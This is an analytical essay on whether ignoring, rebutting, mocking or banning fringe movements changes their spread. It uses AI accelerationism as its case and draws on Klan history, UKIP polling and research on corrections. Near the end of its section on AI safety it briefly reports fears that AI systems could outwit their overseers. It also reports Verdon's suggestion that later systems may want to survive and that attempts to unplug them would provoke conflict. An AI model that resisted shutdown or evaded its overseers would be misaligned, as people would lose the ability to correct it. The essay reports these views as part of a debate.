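# Whether silence, moderation, ridicule or rebuttal changes how far fringe movements spread, with AI accelerationism as the case

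## What it means for a fringe idea to spread, and what AI accelerationists believe

A fringe movement is a group of people who promote a view that most of the relevant public or profession rejects, such as anti-vaccine campaigners, flat-earthers or neo-Nazis. Opponents can ignore, restrict, debate or mock the movement, talk with its members, or adopt part of its programme. Social scientists have studied these responses mostly in far-right, conspiracist and anti-vaccine movements. AI accelerationism, the view that companies should develop artificial intelligence as fast as possible with little or no restriction, is a newer and odder case. It is lawful, and several of its supporters are very rich. AI safety advocates have the most reason to answer it, since they argue publicly that advanced AI poses severe risks and needs restraint.

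A public answer to a fringe movement may persuade the people who hear it, but it also draws attention to the movement, and some of those people would otherwise never have encountered its ideas. This effect is usually called amplification, meaning growth in a movement's audience caused by other people's attention, including hostile attention.

In 2026, documentary makers interviewed Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded effective accelerationism (e/acc), at a conference in Berkeley where many of the guests feared AI. In the recording, which the podcast Manifold released, one of the film-makers told Verdon that a guest had objected to the interview: "You're gonna give this guy a platform?" The film-maker had replied that people should hear the best arguments and decide for themselves. Verdon then unintentionally gave the guest's objection some support. He said that when e/acc began, Twitter's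 algorithm rewarded all engagement, violent disagreement as much as violent agreement, and that he built a deliberately extreme persona to suit it. Verdon has a stake in how e/acc's story is told, and he was describing one platform at one time. Still, the guest and the film-maker could both have been right, because the guest was worried about how many people would listen and the film-maker was thinking about what they would conclude.

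### What counts as fringe, and what counts as spread

"Fringe" describes how accepted an idea is, not whether it is true. Most geologists dismissed continental drift for decades before the evidence for plate tectonics won them over. An idea's standing can also change quickly. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, research on the dangers of AI was a cottage field for decades, and its adherents became public figures only after the success of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some accelerationist claims are more fringe than others. The claim that markets should set the pace of AI has powerful supporters, while few people openly defend the claim that AI should replace humanity.

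The claim that a movement is spreading can mean any of five things. Reach is how many people encounter the movement's ideas. Agreement is how far those people come to share them. Perceived support is how many other people someone thinks share them. This estimate can be badly wrong and still matter, because people speak up more readily when they think others agree. Membership is how many people identify with the movement and take part in it. Influence is the movement's effect on the small number of legislators, executives, investors and engineers whose decisions affect everyone else.

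Different measures of a movement's spread can move in opposite directions. A hostile documentary may expose more people to a movement's ideas but lower agreement with them. A movement can also lose half its members while winning the support of a government minister.

In AI, influence on the people who make decisions deserves particular weight. In an interview that Qureshi summarised for the Effective Altruism Forum, the guest argued that so few people have the skill to build the most advanced AI that their personal beliefs affect decisions for a whole civilisation. Verdon puts more weight on how many people hold a view. On Manifold he described a "memetic war" for space in people's minds, worth fighting because policy drifts towards the views that many people hold. If he is right, a critic should care about the general audience, though a few hundred people in San Francisco may matter more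 if Qureshi's guest is right.

### A simple account of membership

Membership is the easiest of the five to put in an equation. Over a month, say:

change in members = (people reached × share who join) − (members × share who leave)

Suppose a hypothetical movement has 10,000 members. Its ideas reach 200,000 outsiders a month, and 0.5% of them, or 1,000 people, join. Each month 8% of members leave. In the first month that is 800 people, so the movement grows by 200. If its reach and both rates stay the same, it will level off at 12,500 members, where the 8% who leave each month equal the 1,000 who join.

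Now suppose a critic debates the movement's leader on a popular programme and wins. The audience includes 200,000 people who had never heard of the movement. Because they hear a good rebuttal at the same time, only 0.1% of them join, but that is 200 members the movement would not otherwise have gained. Also watching are 100,000 people the movement was already reaching, half of its usual audience of 200,000 outsiders. The debate lowers the share of them who join from 0.5% to 0.3%, so the movement loses 200 recruits. The gain and the loss cancel, and the movement grows by 200 that month, as before. If only a quarter of its usual audience had watched, it would have lost 100 recruits and grown by 300. A critic therefore needs to consider how many listeners the movement was already reaching, as well as the quality of the rebuttal.

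Each response aims at a different term of the equation, and each has an obvious way to misfire.

| Response | What critics hope to change | How it could misfire |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | Fewer people reached | Claims stand unanswered, so a larger share joins |
| Bans and reduced visibility | Fewer people reached | Members regroup elsewhere and fewer of them leave |
| Interviews, debates and rebuttals | Smaller share who join | More people reached |
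| Ridicule and stigma | Smaller share who join, because membership embarrasses | More people reached; members close ranks |
| Direct contact with members | Larger share who leave | Too slow to matter against steady recruitment |
| Adopting part of the programme | Smaller share who join, larger share who leave | The rest of the programme looks more respectable |

The equation counts a billionaire and a student as one member each, and it leaves out whether members who stay grow more extreme. It also treats the share who join as fixed, although perceived support probably raises that share as a movement grows. It is still good enough for asking which term any given response changed, and by how much.

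### The argument from thermodynamics

AI accelerationists combine several arguments in different ways, so rebutting one may not affect the others. The most unusual argument comes from e/acc, a self-named online movement that became prominent in 2023. Its name is a jab at effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long taken AI risks seriously.

The founding text is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points that Guillaume Verdon, under the pseudonym "Beff Jezos", and another pseudonymous Twitter user, bayeslord, posted in July 2022. Their argument starts from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, which holds that matter receiving energy from outside tends to rearrange itself into forms that absorb more of that energy and shed it as heat. On this account, such matter becomes life. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's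 *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, from December 2023, Verdon compares life to a fire that seeks out free energy (energy available to do work) and says that a human is far better at producing heat than a rock of similar mass.

The argument then turns to evolution, which favours whatever replicates well. Intelligence does the same job faster, by spotting patterns that lead to resources. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many minds, and capitalism, which moves resources towards the useful ones, is itself a form of intelligence. On this view, the universe therefore tends towards bigger and smarter civilisations, and e/acc aims to help that process along.

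Jezos and bayeslord also argue that regulators slow an economy's adaptation when they narrow the range of things people may try. They draw on Ronald Fisher's theorem of natural selection, which relates the speed at which a population's average fitness rises to the variance in fitness within it. They expect attempts at control to fail anyway, because regulators work from crude models of a chaotic system they can only partly see.

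How much of this does the physics support? The theorem that Jezos and bayeslord cite belongs to a family of results that compare a process with the same process run backwards. In the version due to Gavin Crooks,

P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

where ΔS is the total entropy that the process produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. A process that gives off a great deal of heat is exponentially unlikely to undo itself. It does not follow that, of two different futures, the one that burns more energy is the likelier, since that depends also on how easily matter can get from here to each of them. Nor does the equation tell anyone what to want. A reader made this second point beneath the *Notes* with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, because the universe wills that her nutrients return to the soil.

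Verdon addressed the question of value on Manifold. He called pleasure and pain noisy signals of whether an organism will persist, and proposed measuring progress directly, by the free energy a civilisation captures and uses. This measure is objective, but his critics doubt that it measures anything people have reason to care about.

The podcast's host, Steve Hsu, challenged Verdon on the argument about variety. He suggested that people who worry about AI would accept as much variety as possible so long as the chance of its going very badly for humans stayed low. Verdon replied that nobody can make that trade, because preventing extreme events would also prevent disruptive inventions. But selection improves a population only if the failures die and the others survive, and if a failed experiment kills everybody, nobody is left to learn from it. The disagreement is about whether AI could be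 such an experiment, which Fisher's theorem doesn't address.

### Markets and the cost of delay

The best-known statement of the market case, which doesn't rely on physics, is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by Marc Andreessen (2023), a venture capitalist whose firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in AI. Andreessen argues that growth comes only from population, natural resources and technology. Since he sees populations shrinking and resources as limited, he concludes that lasting growth has to come from technology. He considers markets the best way to find uses for technology because the relevant knowledge is scattered among buyers and sellers and no central planner can collect it, a point he takes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. He also cites William Nordhaus's estimate that the creators of a technology keep about 2% of the value it produces and everyone else gets the rest. Andreessen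 lists the precautionary principle as an enemy. This is roughly the rule that a new technology should wait until someone has shown it to be safe, and he blames it for the failure to build civilian nuclear power on a large scale.

This argument is reasonable for most products, and many economists who have never heard of e/acc would agree with much of it, but it has two familiar limits. Nordhaus's figure measures how the gains from innovation are divided between inventors and everyone else, which doesn't tell us whether a new technology will seriously harm bystanders. Market discipline also works only after a bad product has been sold, when the seller loses customers and either improves or goes out of business. This assumes the damage was small enough for everyone to keep trading.

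Andreessen makes a stronger moral charge. He writes that any slowing of AI will lead to deaths, and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". His examples include deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war.

Leaving aside the word "murder", the argument can be put as a calculation. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 6 million more deaths. Counting only the 8 billion or so people now alive, a year's delay would still save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. People can do this arithmetic correctly and still disagree, since someone who puts that chance at almost zero will find delay monstrous, while someone who puts it at several per cent, and thinks a year of safety work would noticeably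 reduce it, will think the same of haste.

Andreessen puts the risk from AI at practically nothing. AIwire's *‘AI Will Save the World’ Says Marc Andreessen* (2023) quotes him calling the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity "a profound category error", because AI is not a living being shaped by evolution. The murder charge therefore depends on his claim that the risk is so small. A critic who argues about the value of medical progress, which hardly anyone disputes, misses the disagreement about risk.

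### Who would hold the power

Accelerationists also fear that rules in the name of safety will concentrate power. They make the point in two ways.

Andreessen's argument concerns motives. Fortune (2023) reported that he compared AI regulation with Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol. In that comparison, "Baptists" sincerely believed that drink was ruining the country, while "bootleggers" stood to get rich selling it illegally. Andreessen thinks the bootleggers in AI are large companies that would profit if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source rivals, creating what he called a "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" (quoted in Fudzilla, 2023). This is a fair warning about who may write the rules, but it isn't evidence about whether the Baptists are right. Andreessen is open to the same suspicion, as a venture capitalist whose portfolio would bear the cost of regulation.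 Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* makes that objection to both effective altruists and accelerationists, remarking that their philosophies happen to suit people who are becoming extremely wealthy.

Verdon and Hsu worked through an argument on Manifold that would hold even if every regulator were sincere. In this argument, preventing dangerous AI means stopping it in every country, because any country left out could carry on and win. That would take something like a world government, and whoever ran it would control everyone else by deciding which AI systems may exist. Verdon added that such an office attracts the people least fit to hold it, and that anyone who captures the centre of a centralised system controls all of it. He would rather spread AI widely through open-source software and competing laboratories, and he wants a right to own computing power modelled on the American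 right to bear arms. By 2026 he had softened a little, granting that some central control is necessary and that some regulation might be acceptable one day, but he thought it best to have no regulation until people understand how the technology works.

AI safety advocates have good reason to take this argument seriously, since they too fear what a few people could do with a very powerful system. The argument's weak point is its first step. Regulating the handful of companies that can afford the largest AI projects requires far less than policing every basement, and states have limited nuclear weapons by treaty without forming a world government. Verdon rejects the nuclear comparison because, he says, nuclear weapons only destroy, while AI is so useful that China and the United States would both secretly break a pause.

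### AI as humanity's successor

Successionists believe that AI may rightly take humanity's place. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by trial and reward), argued part of the case on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025. He gave four premises: no government or consensus directs humanity as a whole, researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. He concluded that succession, either to AI or to AI-augmented humans, is inevitable.

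This is an incomplete argument that succession is good, and Sutton does not pretend otherwise. He says that the outcome could be good or bad, that people should try to make it good, and that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. He suggests that people could choose to see AIs as offspring and take pride in them. His host, Dwarkesh Patel, accepted all four steps of the argument but was not reassured. Patel pointed out that Nazis were human, and that nobody would happily hand the future to a generation of them just because they were descendants.

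Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, goes further. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* quotes his definition of a "worthy successor" as a posthuman intelligence so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly prefer that it, rather than humanity, govern and determine the future of life. Faggella thinks creating one should be the moral aim of advanced AI. In 2025 he held a symposium on the subject for AI researchers and philosophers at a $30 million mansion, according to a WIRED report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. The sentiment is older than e/acc. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) describes a 2015 quarrel in which Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life.

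Opponents of e/acc often call it successionist, and the quotation that best supports them comes from the *Notes*, which says e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". *The People Who Want AI to Replace Humanity*, a Vox article, describes the movement's aim as building advanced AI quickly "even at the expense of humanity". Sympathisers call this a smear. One commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a LessWrong post, argued that Verdon does not expect AI to kill everyone and would consider a world with less consciousness worse. The New Atlantis reports that both founders have repeatedly said they support work on aligning AI with human welfare. Verdon told Hsu that he hopes for a symbiosis and expects engineered humans, human-machine hybrids and pure machines all to exist.

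The fairest reading is probably that e/acc's founders do not want humans to die out, have no objection in principle to other minds taking the lead, and trust competition to produce a good result. If a critic tells an audience that the founders favour extinction, the founders can easily rebut the claim.

### Where the positions conflict

AI accelerationists are a coalition held together largely by shared opponents. Andreessen and the successionists directly contradict each other. Andreessen writes in his manifesto that "All the machines work for us" and that humans will always be the masters of technology, while Sutton expects the most intelligent things to end up with the power. Yet Andreessen puts Beff Jezos and bayeslord at the top of his list of "patron saints".

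Andreessen and Verdon also judge progress by different standards. Andreessen counts falling prices, longer lives and satisfied wants, all of which benefit someone. Verdon counts captured energy, and told Hsu that suffering is not an objective quantity from the standpoint of physics. The two measures have mostly risen together since the Industrial Revolution, so people have rarely had to choose between them. They would conflict in a future where machines use vast amounts of energy and humans are poor or absent.

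Another tension lies inside e/acc. Verdon says that nobody has the power to stop progress, but also that a campaign is needed to keep "doomers", his word for people who fear catastrophe from AI, from strangling it. He reconciles these claims through "hyperstition", the idea that believing in a future makes it more likely. On this view, people who dwell on AI disaster help bring it about by steering research towards the dangers they describe, and the best thing they could do is stop thinking about it. Verdon wants silence about doom because of much the same worry about amplification that led the guest in Berkeley to want silence about him.

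Accelerationists share a demand for speed, but not all of their arguments support it. Someone who wants a worthy successor to humanity has reason to care which successor arrives, and might prefer to wait. Sutton's argument for succession does not require it to happen soon. The arguments from the market and from the losses caused by delay do support haste, but they do not depend on AI succeeding humanity.

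### The other accelerationism, and the case for AI safety

A far-right doctrine is also called accelerationism. Its followers, mostly neo-Nazis, believe that liberal societies are beyond reform and that murder and sabotage will hasten their collapse and make way for a white state. The man who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 endorsed the idea in his manifesto. AI accelerationists want the present economic system to run faster, not collapse. One uncomfortable connection is Nick Land, the philosopher whom both the *Notes* and Andreessen's manifesto credit for their picture of capitalism and technology. Land has advocated eugenics and what he calls "hyper-racism", as Citation Needed points out. People can borrow his account of capital without sharing those views, and neither text calls for violence. The distinction between the two movements matters for fairness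 and for interpreting the evidence, because some of the research on bans concerns violent groups.

Citation Needed accuses both accelerationists and critics who fear a catastrophe of treating superintelligent AI as imminent, and so distracting people from harms AI already does, such as biased algorithms and the erosion of artists' rights.

AI safety advocates start from the fact that developers train modern AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and cannot reliably tell what aims a system has acquired. A more capable system will find more ways to pursue an aim its makers never foresaw, so a small error in the aim becomes more dangerous. If a system could outwit the people in charge, they might have no chance to correct the mistake, and the trial and error that markets depend on would no longer help. Competition also gives every laboratory a reason to hurry. Advocates conclude that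 developers should slow down, or at least do more to prove their systems are safe before proceeding. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That May, leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement warning of a "risk of extinction from AI", according to The New Atlantis. Accelerationists dispute the early steps of the safety argument. Andreessen denies that a machine can have aims of the relevant kind. Verdon told Hsu that today's systems have little or no interest in their own survival, and that if later ones acquire it, a human culture bent on unplugging them will start the war it fears.

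## Silence as a response

The simplest response to a fringe movement is to say nothing about it. Critics who stay silent hope that fewer people will hear of the movement, but they give up the chance to dissuade those who do from joining.

### How hostile coverage can recruit

The technology researcher danah boyd (2018), in *Media Manipulation, Strategic Amplification, and Responsible Journalism*, explained to an audience of journalists, step by step, how an article condemning a movement can help it.

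The process starts with a spectacle that reporters will find hard to resist. Within days of the 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, conspiracy theorists were asking whether it was a hoax. They coined the phrase "crisis actors" for the witnesses who appeared on television. After later shootings, they used fake social media accounts to ask journalists whether the witnesses were crisis actors. Even journalists who said no would spread the phrase by repeating it.

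The journalist's denial then gives the audience a phrase to search for. Most people believe the journalist and move on, but a few distrust the news and look the phrase up. Hardly anyone else has written about a phrase that conspiracy theorists have just invented, so the first results tend to be the conspiracy theorists' own pages and videos. Michael Golebiewski, who worked on Microsoft's search engine Bing, calls this lack of other material a "data void". In 2018 boyd thought the problem was worst on YouTube, which had less material to fill the void and recommended more videos to anyone who watched the first.

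The last step is martyrdom, in which the movement's leaders present being shut out by a newspaper or online service as proof that powerful people are hiding the truth. When several technology companies removed the channels of the conspiracy theorist Alex Jones in August 2018, news programmes discussed the decision at length, and boyd says thousands of curious people downloaded his app.

In 2018 a man drove a van into pedestrians in Toronto, killing 10 people, and many news reports mentioned his link to "incels", an online subculture of misogynistic men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Searches for the term rose 20-fold in a day and afterwards stayed higher than before the attack, according to Nieman Reports' *When you see me on the news, you’ll know who I am*. That is a large increase in reach, but most of those people were probably trying to understand the attack, and nobody knows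 how many came to agree with what they found. When boyd says that denials "boomerang", she is talking about a small and distrustful part of the audience, and she supports the claim with examples, not measurements.

### The case for strategic silence

The best-known phrase for this worry comes from *The Oxygen of Amplification*, by the communications scholar Whitney Phillips (2018). In this metaphor, a movement is a fire and journalists control some of its oxygen. Phillips interviewed reporters about how hate groups had used the news media between 2016 and 2018. The reporters described pressure to deliver page views, an urge to cover trolls, and disgust at finding they had accidentally spread extremist ideas.

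One of Phillips's tests for whether reporters should cover a story is whether it has already spread beyond the community where it began. If it hasn't, even a scathing article may give it its first large audience, but silence prevents much less once the story has spread. She also cares about who appears in a story. She told Nieman Reports that a 2017 New York Times profile of a far-right Midwesterner, widely remembered as "the Nazi next door", left out the neighbours who might have been his targets.

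In *Stop the Presses?*, Joan Donovan and danah boyd define strategic silence as the use of editorial discretion for the public good. They put the burden of proof on those who want to publish. In *The case for quarantining extremist ideas* (2018), they wrote that outlets that cannot argue that their reporting serves a just and ethical society "must opt for silence". They argue that editors already decide every day what to leave out, and that declining to spread someone's views doesn't prevent that person from speaking. The word "silence" outraged journalists, and both researchers later preferred the term "strategic amplification".

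Supporters of silence compare coverage of extremism with coverage of suicide. A prominent report of a suicide can lead other people to kill themselves. Researchers call this the Werther effect, after a Goethe novel whose hero shoots himself. The evidence for it is good. A 2020 review in the British Medical Journal by Thomas Niederkrotenthaler and colleagues pooled studies of celebrity suicides and found that suicides rose by about 13% in the period after the news broke. Many newsrooms therefore avoid describing the method or putting the death in a sensational headline.

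Suicide reporting shows that responsible journalists sometimes withhold details to save lives, but it is a limited guide to covering political movements. Suicide guidelines still allow the story and mostly change how reporters tell it. A political movement, unlike a person who has died, can also keep publishing and recruiting, and can complain about the lack of coverage. Mass shootings are a closer parallel because some killers want fame, but the evidence of contagion is mixed. Sherry Towers and colleagues found in 2015 that high-profile mass killings with firearms were followed by others soon afterwards. Adam Lankford's later research did not find this short-term contagion, though it left open the possibility that imitators act much later.

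Erik Wemple, a media critic at The Washington Post, objected that such silence can suppress legitimate reporting and conflict with the public's right to know. His objection grows stronger as the people being ignored gain power. Readers may lose far more when a newspaper ignores the opinions of an investor who advises a government than when it ignores a neo-Nazi with 50 followers.

### The Klan and the New York World

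Donovan and boyd's main historical example is the Ku Klux Klan. William Simmons refounded the Klan in Georgia in 1915, and it grew slowly until 1920, when he hired the publicists Edward Clarke and Elizabeth Tyler. They built a sales force of recruiters who kept part of each ten-dollar membership fee. In September 1921 the New York World ran a front-page exposé for 21 consecutive days, and about 20 other newspapers carried it. The series listed 152 outrages, including four killings and 41 floggings. It won a Pulitzer Prize and, according to *Charles M. Blow on when the media gives a platform to hate*, attracted two million readers across the country.

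According to a popular story, the New York World printed the Klan's membership form to show how sinister it was, and readers cut it out, filled it in and joined. By 1924 the Klan had between two and five million members.

Part of the story has reasonable support. Scavone, in *The Ku Klux Klan Spreads Terror In The South*, reports that more than 200 applications to start local chapters arrived soon after the series, some on forms taken from newspapers. If each application represented 50 men, 200 applications would mean 10,000 recruits.

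The larger numbers are inferences. Donovan and boyd say that thousands of readers joined, citing the historian Felix Harcourt. But in an interview with WNYC Studios, Harcourt put the Klan's gain in the hundreds of thousands, perhaps a hundred times as many, and said that new members "reportedly" cut out the forms. In AAIHS's *The Black Press and the Ku Klux Klan*, he also quotes Klan leaders boasting that the press had "more than any other agency, increased the membership". They had good reason to say so, since critics who believe that criticism helps the Klan may stop criticising it.

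Congress also held hearings on the Klan in October 1921, at which Simmons spent three days denying everything. He later said that "Congress made us". The paid recruiters kept working throughout that autumn. Most importantly, the Klan was already growing very fast. The Evening Huronite (1937), a South Dakota newspaper, gave estimates of 5,000 members in June 1920 and 100,000 in October 1921. That is a twentyfold increase in 16 months, most of them before the exposé. Another 16 months at the same rate would have brought the Klan to two million members by February 1923, even without the exposé.

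Movements seldom keep up such a pace, so the exposé may have helped to sustain it. The starting figure is also uncertain. The October 1921 figure includes people who joined in the first few weeks after the series, and the World's opening article put the Klan at more than half a million members, five times the later estimate. If the World was right, most of the Klan's early growth came before the exposé, so the exposé can explain less of it.

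Some historians doubt that the series backfired. Kneebone (2015) argues that it aroused opposition, supplied arguments that other critics later used, and pushed the Klan away from vigilante violence and towards politics. That change could have saved lives even as membership rose, but it could also have made the Klan more influential. In 1924 the Klan helped to elect 11 governors. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois (1921), in *Ku Klux Klan*, written two months after the series began, was sure that it had finished the Klan, writing that "their power is ended". He was badly wrong about the numbers, so a humiliating exposé does not necessarily shrink a movement.

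Black newspapers of the time argued over the same choice. Some kept what they called a "dignified silence". Others reported only the Klan's embarrassments, such as cancelled parades and rejected donations. The Messenger, a socialist monthly, rejected as a "vicious fallacy" the idea that writing against the Klan advertised it. The magazine compared the Klan to a fire that would burn itself out if ignored, but only after killing people who could have been saved.

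Harcourt mainly criticizes the large white newspapers, which found they could sell copies by covering Klan rallies and parades without taking a position. Day after day, their readers learned that the Klan was controversial and very popular. This coverage raised perceived support for the Klan even without praising it.

The American Nazi Party of the 1960s provides a better test, because some local newspapers covered it and others did not. Jewish organisations had asked editors to keep quiet, a policy they called "quarantine". Donovan and boyd told Nieman Reports that the party recruited more members where local papers covered its resurgence than where the organisations had persuaded them not to. The comparison favours silence, but recruitment may also have led to coverage, since papers had more to report in towns where the party was already active.

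### News coverage and votes

Political parties are easier to study than secret societies because pollsters measure their support every month. One useful case is the UK Independence Party (UKIP), a right-wing populist party that campaigned for Britain to leave the European Union. Its critics often complained that journalists gave it too much attention.

Murphy and Devine, in *Does Media Coverage Drive Public Support for UKIP*, used monthly figures from January 2004 to April 2017 to test whether changes in newspaper coverage came before or after changes in the party's support. They predicted each month's poll rating from earlier ratings and earlier coverage, and predicted each month's coverage in the same way. Coverage predicted later support, but support did not predict later coverage, though it should have if journalists were only following the polls. In some periods UKIP's support was flat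 or falling, then rose after newspapers wrote more about the party. Devine wrote in The Conversation that they had allowed for public concern about immigration, election results and other important moments for the party.

The effect was small. Gulf Times reported that even a month with an "exceptionally large" increase in coverage might later raise UKIP's national poll rating by just 1%, a fraction of its rise over those years. Murphy warned against concluding that the press was the main cause of the party's success. The method could also mislead, because journalists may sense a change in the public mood before pollsters record it. Their articles would then seem to cause a rise that had already begun.

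Britain's electoral system may make the result more telling. Most earlier research came from countries with proportional representation, where a small party can turn a little extra support into seats. That is harder in Britain, so voters there had less reason to start supporting UKIP after reading about it, but some apparently did.

Coverage of a party's favourite subject can help it too. Other researchers tracked individual British people over several years and compared their support for UKIP with the amount of news about terrorism and the Islamic State group. When that coverage rose from a fairly low level to a fairly high one, people became 3.6% more likely to support UKIP. An editor who kept UKIP off the front page but ran many terrorism stories there might still have helped the party. Editors who ignored AI accelerationists would face a similar problem, because every impressive new AI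 product draws attention to the movement's subject.

### Whether a correction spreads the claim

A critic who corrects a false claim also risks making it more believable. People tend to believe what feels familiar, and it is hard to deny a claim without repeating it. Once people forget the correction, the claim might still feel more familiar than it did before. Psychologists call this a familiarity backfire effect.

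For years this idea shaped advice to teachers and journalists to avoid repeating myths, but the evidence for it was thin. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020), in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, traced the only clear demonstration to an unpublished manuscript about a flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. Half an hour after reading the flyer, people misremembered many of the myths as facts and thought worse of the vaccine than people who had not seen the flyer. When another team later tested the same flyer, it reduced misconceptions over a week, and more than a facts-only version did.

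The remaining gap was the case that matters most for silence, in which people first encounter a false claim through its correction. Ecker and colleagues ran three experiments on this with 1,718 American adults. They chose obscure claims, half of them true and half false, and presented them like social media posts. Each correction showed only the claim, the word "FALSE" and a red cross. A week later, participants rated statements that someone who believed the claim would tend to accept. The researchers turned these ratings into a score from 0 to 10, where a higher score means reasoning more in line with the false claims.

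| Experiment | People in the experiment | Score of those who never saw the claims | Score of those who saw only corrections, a week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 371 | 5.06 | 5.40 |
| 2 | 939 | 5.01 | 4.99 |
| 3, with an easy side task | 408 | 5.11 | 4.74 |
| 3, with a hard side task | the same 408 | 5.11 | 5.08 |

The first experiment found a small backfire effect, but the second, which repeated it with larger groups, found none. In the third, participants had to memorise a pattern of dots while reading each correction. When the pattern was easy, the corrections made people less inclined to reason from the false claims. When it was hard, which should have left them with little more than a vague sense of familiarity, the corrections had no effect. Across the three experiments, Ecker and colleagues calculated that the scores were about nine times more likely if corrections had no effect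 than if they had one.

This is good evidence that a correction doesn't mislead the average reader, but weaker evidence about recruitment. Across the three experiments, 494 people saw only the corrections and answered questions a week later. If one person in a thousand sought out the movement behind a claim in response to a correction, the experiments would probably have included no such person, but a television audience of two million would include 2,000. The claims were also trivia, with no movement behind them to find. So boyd may be right about a few distrustful people, and Ecker and colleagues may be right about everyone else.

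Ecker and colleagues also warn that denying a claim can leave its frame in place, meaning the wider view of a subject that its wording implies. An official who says there are "no plans for a carbon tax" may convince people that no tax is coming and still leave them thinking of climate policy as a tax. Similarly, a critic who keeps insisting that AI safety advocates are not "doomers" has accepted the accelerationists' term.

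### The rise and fall of the backfire effect

The other kind of backfire, which researchers call the worldview backfire effect, concerns identity. A correction that threatens someone's political views might provoke them to think of counterarguments and leave them more convinced than before.

Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler made the backfire effect famous in 2010 with *When Corrections Fail*. In their first experiment, 130 students read a mock news article in which President George W. Bush suggested that Iraq had possessed weapons of mass destruction. Some versions added that an official American report had found no stockpiles. Conservatives who read this correction were more likely than other conservatives to believe that the weapons had existed. In a second experiment, they told some participants that Bush's tax cuts had not increased government revenue. Among conservatives, 67% of those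 who read the correction believed that the cuts had increased revenue, compared with 36% of those who did not.

Nyhan and Reifler found that only some corrections backfire, and their samples were small. The idea that corrections backfire spread well beyond what the data supported, perhaps because nearly everyone has lost an argument with a relative who only became more convinced. If corrections generally backfired, that would be a powerful argument for silence, since speaking would strengthen the convictions of the people the critic hoped to change.

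Other researchers then tried to reproduce the effect. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran five experiments with more than 10,100 people on 52 political issues, choosing divisive subjects where a backfire seemed most likely. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), they reported that no correction reliably produced one. People generally moved towards the facts, even when those facts hurt their own side. Kathryn Haglin had also found no backfire when she repeated a later experiment by Nyhan and Reifler, in which correcting a myth about the flu vaccine had made worried people less willing to have it.

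Nyhan and Reifler accepted the new evidence and joined Wood and Porter in testing corrections of claims that Donald Trump made during the 2016 presidential campaign. The corrections made his supporters' beliefs about crime and unemployment more accurate, but did not make them like him less. In 2021 Nyhan wrote that backfire effects are rare and do not explain why false political beliefs last so long.

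The failed replications remove one reason for silence. They don't show that corrections shrink movements, because someone can accept a correction and remain a loyal supporter. They also concern claims that a fact-checker can mark true or false. A fact-checker could correct an accelerationist's wrong figure for the cost of regulation, but can't yet rate the belief that competition will keep AI safe, because that belief is a forecast.

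### Where silence breaks down

Silence works only if nearly everyone keeps it, but news outlets compete for readers. By some estimates the New York World gained more than 100,000 readers from its Klan series, and an editor who ignored the Klan would have lost those readers. If 20 editors each have a 95% chance of holding back from a story and decide independently, the chance that all of them hold back is only 36%, and with 50 editors it falls to 8%.

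In 2010 Terry Jones, the pastor of a Florida church with no more than 50 members, threatened on social media to burn copies of the Quran. In boyd's account, most large news organisations ignored him at first, but bloggers and smaller outlets did not, and he used their coverage to put pressure on the rest. Hillary Clinton, then US Secretary of State, soon publicly regretted the attention he was getting. Jones promised not to go ahead, and the coverage faded. In March 2011 he oversaw a Quran burning. Violent protests followed in Afghanistan, and at least 12 people died, including at least seven United Nations workers. Silence failed twice, first because a few outlets covered Jones anyway, and later because he wanted attention and could do something worse to get it back.

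Editors find it easier to agree on a narrow rule, such as not naming a killer. After the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch, a review of 6,337 news stories found that only 14% of American publications named the killer. Outlets lose very little by leaving out a name, because they can still report everything that readers want to know.

Silence also loses its value as an idea becomes better known. A critic's attack could multiply a movement's audience many times over if the movement has reached only 1% of the public, but can't double it if the movement has reached 60%, when most people listening will already have heard its side. A movement can also pay for its own publicity. The Klan eventually had a newspaper syndicate, the Kourier, which mixed attacks on Catholics with recipes and crosswords. AI accelerationists have podcasts, venture capital and allies in government, so anyone who proposes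 ignoring e/acc has to explain whose attention the movement still needs.

The remaining drawback of silence is that it leaves people who have already met the movement's claims without a correction. In the second experiment by Ecker and colleagues, people who had seen the false claims a week earlier with no correction scored 5.51, against 5.01 for those who had never seen them. People who had seen the claims and then the corrections scored 4.98, so even a one-word correction removed the effect of that exposure. Silence therefore protects only people who would not hear the claim without a rebuttal.

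Strategic silence, followed too strictly, would create data voids, the gaps in search results that manipulators look for. One of boyd's examples is the search "did the Holocaust exist?" If historians consider the question beneath them and never answer it, Holocaust deniers will supply the results. She advises journalists, among other things, to make clear explanatory videos that start from the questions people already have. A critic can follow that advice without adding much to a movement's reach, because a page that answers an obscure claim will be read mostly by people who have already heard the claim and searched for it.

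## Bans and reduced visibility on online platforms

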